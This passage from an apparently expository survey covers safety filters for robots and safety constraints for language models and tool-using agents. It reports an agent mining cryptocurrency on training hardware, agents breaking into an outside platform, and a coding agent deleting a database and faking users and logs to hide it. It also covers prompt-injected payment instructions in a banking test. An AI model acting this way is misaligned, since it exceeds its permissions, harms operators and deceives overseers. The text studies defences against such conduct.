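*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a study from Munich, describes the strictest check in any of these cases. A robot arm sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a forkful of food into a mouth, though the measured feeding trials used a printed face. The arm's policy had learned from 50 human demonstrations per task, so the study tests a safety filter rather than reinforcement learning.

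Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter computes everywhere the arm and the person could reach while the arm brakes to a stop. If the two regions overlap, the arm may continue only when a collision would be too weak to hurt the person. The energy limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 for a hand the arm could trap, and 0.001 for an eye. If the check fails, the arm brakes along its planned path.

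Römer and colleagues ran 30 trials for each of four combinations of task and policy. With the filter, the arm never broke the safety rule and completed 80 per cent of its tasks. Without it, the arm completed 79 per cent but was in an unsafe state 56 per cent of the time. "Unsafe" means the arm *could* have hit the person too hard, so the figure does not count injuries.

Braking on the path mattered for the success rate. On the sorting task, a control barrier function that pushed the arm away from the person reduced the success rate from 80 to 43 per cent, because it moved the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered.

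Less physical evidence supports the Munich work on cars and ships. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) combines learning agents with formal checks for road traffic and for navigation at sea. Its evidence for safety in training and use comes from numerical experiments. The hardware tests showed that the checks run fast enough.

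### How much do the clean records show?

Most of these records are short. By the $3/n$ rule for failure-free tests, they still allow quite high failure rates.

| Machine | Clean record | Failure rate it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Car after training | 250 metres | One intervention every 83 metres |
| Walking robot, efficient walk | 45 minutes | One fall every 15 minutes |
| Walking robot, narrow walk | 29 minutes | One fall every 10 minutes |
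| Fighter jet | 21 flights | One pilot takeover in every 7 or 8 flights |
| Robot arm with filter | 120 trials | One violation in every 40 trials |

The car's final drive therefore shows that it learned to follow that road, but gives almost no information about its safety. The walking robot's two clean results are also partly due to short training. The jet flew few missions, with two pilots watching, and the table includes only the times they took over.

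The robot arm is different because its safety case rests mainly on a proof. The 120 trials show that the software works and that its assumptions held in the laboratory, but they could not show what happens if a person moves faster than the filter assumes.

### What did the prior knowledge cost?

The car needed very little prior knowledge, apart from some learning settings that the team had tuned in a simulator. Instead, it needed a driver for every minute of training. This is practical for 15 minutes, but the driver time required grows with every hour of training and every car.

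For the cooling plants, writing down the limits took most of the effort. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but nobody had asked them for a complete list of rules. Some limits in the first list conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action, and others ruled out actions that the existing controller took routinely. Luo and colleagues had to find these errors during the trials and correct them with Trane.

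The data also needed work. Some sensors were stuck, some had drifted, and some used different units from the limits. The team chose 50 of the 176 available measurements by hand and wrote a fixed rule for how many chillers to run. The plant's own records covered less than a year. They were of little help in predicting the effects of other actions because the existing controller nearly always did the same things.

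Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid building a detailed physical model of each building, but they replaced that model with a large amount of other expert knowledge.

Other projects took much of their safety analysis from earlier work. The jet used safety trips that were more than 20 years old. The arm's filter used published joint limits and injury thresholds from earlier studies. The walking robot used a standard simplified model, but the team still had to adjust the trigger set on the real robot while it moved at random.

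Krasowski writes that engineers often have a model of the vehicle, or can estimate one from recorded motion, but cannot know what other road users will do. The safety rule is also difficult to write, because if it is too cautious, standing still is the only action that can be proved safe at a busy junction.

### Do they keep learning, and do the results carry over?

Only the cooling agents kept learning in regular operation. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent every day and let it try a promising but uncertain action on 5 per cent of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day. The limits on settings held no matter how the agent changed. The limits on sensor readings were less secure, because the agent checked them with the same networks it retrained each day.

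The car and the walking robot learned on the hardware, but only for the length of an experiment. The jet's agents learned in simulation, and engineers loaded new versions between flights and sometimes in the air, as Defense News reported in *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). These updates made the independent safety trips especially useful, because nobody had to prove the trips again for each new agent.

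A check that works for many agents may still apply to only one machine. The cooling algorithm worked at two sites, but each site needed its own list of sensors, settings and limits. A checklist from the first site made it much quicker to find data faults at the second, but Luo and colleagues say that each building must need far less engineering before the algorithm can be widely used.

Newer work on robots has the same limitation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method, independent of the type of robot, for learning alongside a recovery policy, but each environment still needs its own recovery policy and safe region size. The Google team had to change the settings even between two four-legged robots from the same maker. On the larger one, the recovery controller took over whenever the body dropped below 40 centimetres. The smaller A1 walks with its body at 20 to 30 centimetres, so its agent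 would never have had control with that setting.

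## Does the case for prior analysis hold for language models and software agents?

The machines described so far have positions, speeds and temperatures, which engineers can measure and limit. A language model produces text, and a software agent built on one also sends commands to other programs. Developers have often made language models safer in the older way, by penalising the harmful answers they give during training so that such answers become less likely.

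### A cost for harmful answers

The usual training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$, which gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

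They first wrote down a strict rule, $C(y,x) \le 0$ for every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$. As this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they settled for a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Suppose $d$ is zero and the model gives nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5. The average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit despite one very harmful answer.

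A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost during training. *BeaverTails* (2023) calls the algorithm PPO-Lagrangian, which is also the name of a method in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym comparison.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model was small and is now more than three years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The procedure relied on failures throughout. Dai and colleagues chose a starting model that gave both harmless and harmful answers, and from the second round onwards researchers provoked harmful answers to find new training prompts.

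Later methods use the two scores differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) went back to a fixed penalty, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text.

### Keeping every policy within the limit

Training with a Lagrange multiplier can produce many unsafe policies before it reaches a safe one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy these intermediate policies. Some algorithms also run slightly altered copies of the current policy to find out which changes help, and these copies may exceed the safety limits even if the current policy does not.

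Their method replaces the multiplier with a *log-barrier*. Let $V_r$ be the policy's expected helpfulness, $V_{g_i}$ its expected score on harmlessness requirement $i$, and $b_i$ the lowest acceptable score. Training maximises

$$V_r + \eta \sum_i \log\big(V_{g_i} - b_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The bracket is the safety margin. As it approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no gain in helpfulness can make up for reaching the limit.

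Because of the logarithm's slope, an improvement in harmlessness gets a weight of $\eta$ divided by the margin. With $\eta = 0.01$, the weight rises from 0.02 at a margin of 0.5 to 1 at a margin of 0.01. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, this weight rises before the policy breaks the limit.

A large update could still jump over the barrier, so the algorithm limits each step so that no margin can shrink by more than half. A margin of 0.08 can fall to 0.04 and then to 0.02, but never to zero. The control barrier function for the cart limits how much the gap to the wall can shrink in much the same way.

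The algorithm has to estimate these margins from yes-or-no judgements. Evaluators compare two answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also judge whether a single answer meets each requirement. If a share $p$ of them prefers one answer, a standard statistical model puts the difference in score at

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 1 when $p$ is 73 per cent. To allow for errors, the algorithm uses a cautious estimate of each margin, near the bottom of its plausible range.

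Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs, including the altered copies, stays within the limits, and training ends close to the best permitted policy. The limits still apply only to averages. The proof requires a starting policy known to meet every limit with a margin, a known relation between scores and judgements, and bounds on how sharply behaviour can change with the model's parameters.

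They tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but froze those and trained only eight added ones. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models replaced human evaluators. With an earlier method based on multipliers, 43.5 per cent of the intermediate policies broke the limit, whereas none did with the log-barrier. The log-barrier raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the earlier method.

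The experiment used about 524,000 simulated judgements for each of its 300 updates, or 157 million in all, which real evaluators could hardly have supplied. The number of judgements used in the proof also includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters. That power is 32,768 for eight parameters and $10^{30}$ for a million. The experiment supports the principle, but the method is far from practical for training a whole model.

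### When does a violation in training matter?

If a language model writes a harmful sentence in a closed test environment and only a rater reads it, the sentence does little harm except to the rater. This resembles a crash in a simulator. The case for avoiding every violation while training a chatbot this way is therefore weak, unless someone releases an intermediate version.

An agent with tools is different because its actions may reach real systems. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with an agent that could run code. A firewall reported security violations from the training servers, and the developers traced them to the agent's commands. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though no task called for either. The developers had relied on a sandbox that failed to contain the agent's mistakes.

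METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform, in July 2026, during an evaluation rather than during training. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) adds that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

Safe answers in conversation do not guarantee safe actions either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, with and without tools. Models sometimes refused an unsafe request in chat but carried it out when they had tools, in the worst case for 66 per cent of the refused requests. Training a model to refuse in text may therefore do little to prevent unsafe actions.

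### Checking a command before it runs

Software agents usually act through *tool calls*, structured commands such as "cancel reservation" followed by a booking number. A checking program can inspect each call before it runs, much as a safety filter inspects an acceleration. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security outside it. The fighter jet's safety trips worked on the same principle.

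The simplest check is whether the agent has permission to use a tool. An agent without access to a payment tool cannot use it to make a payment, whatever the model writes. Finer rules allow or block a call based on its details and the records it would change.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested such rules on a simulated airline help desk. The booking system carried out any correctly formatted command, even one that broke the airline's policy. They added four fixed checks, or *gates*. One gate looked up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and the flights already taken before allowing a cancellation. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 42.0 per cent of its tasks, up from 29.6 per cent. Blocking a forbidden change kept the records correct, so the agent could still finish the task properly.

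The gates varied widely in accuracy. In an audit against the benchmark's correct solutions, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, while a gate for baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42. Both gates were deterministic, so they always gave the same verdict in the same situation, but this did not make the verdicts correct. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. This is a weakness of plain refusal, which offers no fallback action.

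*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates the writing of such rules. A language model turns a written policy into candidate rules in advance, and an ordinary program checks them for faults. For example, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. The program repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for an airline and 13 per cent for a shop. The remaining rules then check each tool call without using a language model.

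The table shows the results for a model with 26 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
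| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The gate made the airline agent much less active, but the agent still completed at least as many tasks, because most of the changes the gate blocked were wrong. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two rules missing from the compiled set.

False refusals were more of a problem in a banking test, where documents contained planted instructions to send money to an attacker. The gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account in 288 attacked runs. When there was no attack, task success was 70.8 per cent with the gate and 79.2 per cent without it, though with only 16 tasks the true difference is uncertain. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, so the gate refused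 a legitimate payment. In other settings, where ordinary work looks just like an attack, the gate reduced task success by up to 76 percentage points.

Some rules depend on earlier events. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record which messages and files may have influenced each action. One of their rules amounts to

$$\text{external message} \;\wedge\; \text{untrusted influence} \;\wedge\; \text{secret influence} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{deny}.$$

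Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a malicious instruction, then reads a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The email tool is harmless in itself, but the monitor blocks this message because it depends on both an untrusted source and a secret. The monitor does not have to recognise the malicious instruction. The guarantee assumes that the monitor records these influences correctly and that the written policy matches what the user wants.

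A language model can also do the checking. This allows rules that are hard to formalise, but it also brings back errors of judgement. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that one such checker accepted an agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the booking system then rejected the payment for lack of funds. Another blocked a valid change because the agent had not formally offered insurance again to a customer who had already declined it.

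### Predicting the consequences of an action

The gates above check rules about the next action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) instead try to compute a safe set for language-model agents. They define failure by what happens in the world rather than by what the agent says. For a shopping agent, the safety margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

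The test set a budget of $50 and let the agent remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains $120 of goods and the five most expensive items cost $60 together. The agent can then reduce the total only to $60, so failure is already unavoidable before it has spent anything, as it is for a physical cart moving too fast to stop.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate the safety value and suggest a recovery action. The model stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts, while the same model without this training did so from five. In a driving simulation described in text, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for the best general-purpose model they tested. But it recognised only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. It had also learned from simulated failures,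 and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks for software agents have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes.

Other systems use a language model to predict the consequences of actions in words. *SafePred* (2026) reports that this raised compliance with safety policies from 93.2 to 100 per cent on computer tasks with long-term risks, and task success from 22.7 to 35.0 per cent.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found less consistent benefits. They let predictions block actions by four models. On office-type tasks, all four followed the safety rules better, but three completed less of their work, and the average task used 6.3 times as much text processing. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for the other three.

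The predictions were less reliable further ahead, where a safe set is most useful. A model could also have high overall accuracy while missing many dangerous actions, because most actions are harmless. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so at least part of the benefit did not come from accurate predictions.

### The missing failure set

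An engineer can state the cart's failure set in one line and its motion in two equations, but no such description exists for a general-purpose language model. Its state would have to include the conversation, the systems it can reach, and the people who will act on its answers. A conformant model would have to cover everything those people might do. If the bounds were wide enough to guarantee that, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the only permitted policy would be not to answer. That can also cause harm, for instance if someone needs urgent medical advice.

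People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53 per cent of the time, even though they judged it separately from helpfulness and had written guidelines. Whether an action is harmful can also depend on context. Sending a list of clients to the company's auditor may be routine, while sending it to a competitor is a leak, and the two tool calls differ only in the address.

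Even a written policy leaves room for interpretation. The airline's rules require the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers only a single change or a whole list of announced changes. In the same conversations, the agent without a gate broke the rules in 66.3 per cent of its changes under the stricter reading and 36.8 per cent under the looser one. Nobody can determine by measurement which reading is right, so someone has to choose one before the analysis can begin.

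### Properties narrow enough to check

The obstacle is much smaller for a specific rule. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to change the system. The rule "this database must continue to exist" has a clear failure set, and checking it requires no theory of harm or model of human behaviour.

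The engineer can work backwards from the failure, as with the cart. Blocking the delete command is not enough, since the agent might also erase the disk that holds the database, or write a script for another program to run overnight. It might also give itself wider permissions, which deletes nothing but makes deletion possible later. A sound design blocks all these routes, for example by giving the agent an account that can neither delete the database nor change its own permissions, and by keeping its scripts away from more powerful accounts. As long as the permission system works as documented, the agent can then do anything else without endangering the database. An undiscovered flaw in that system could leave the database exposed, just as a wet track could stop the cart's brakes from working as expected.

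This protection is narrow, because an agent with permission to edit could blank every record and still satisfy the rule. The coding agent also created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion, and a ban on deleting would not have blocked either action. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore describes its rules as an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete, and recommends testing them on scenarios written by other people.

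In Yu and colleagues' banking test, such a gap remained even though the rule worked perfectly. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent followed the planted instruction and paid someone the user had paid before. The user had not asked for these payments, but the policy allowed them.
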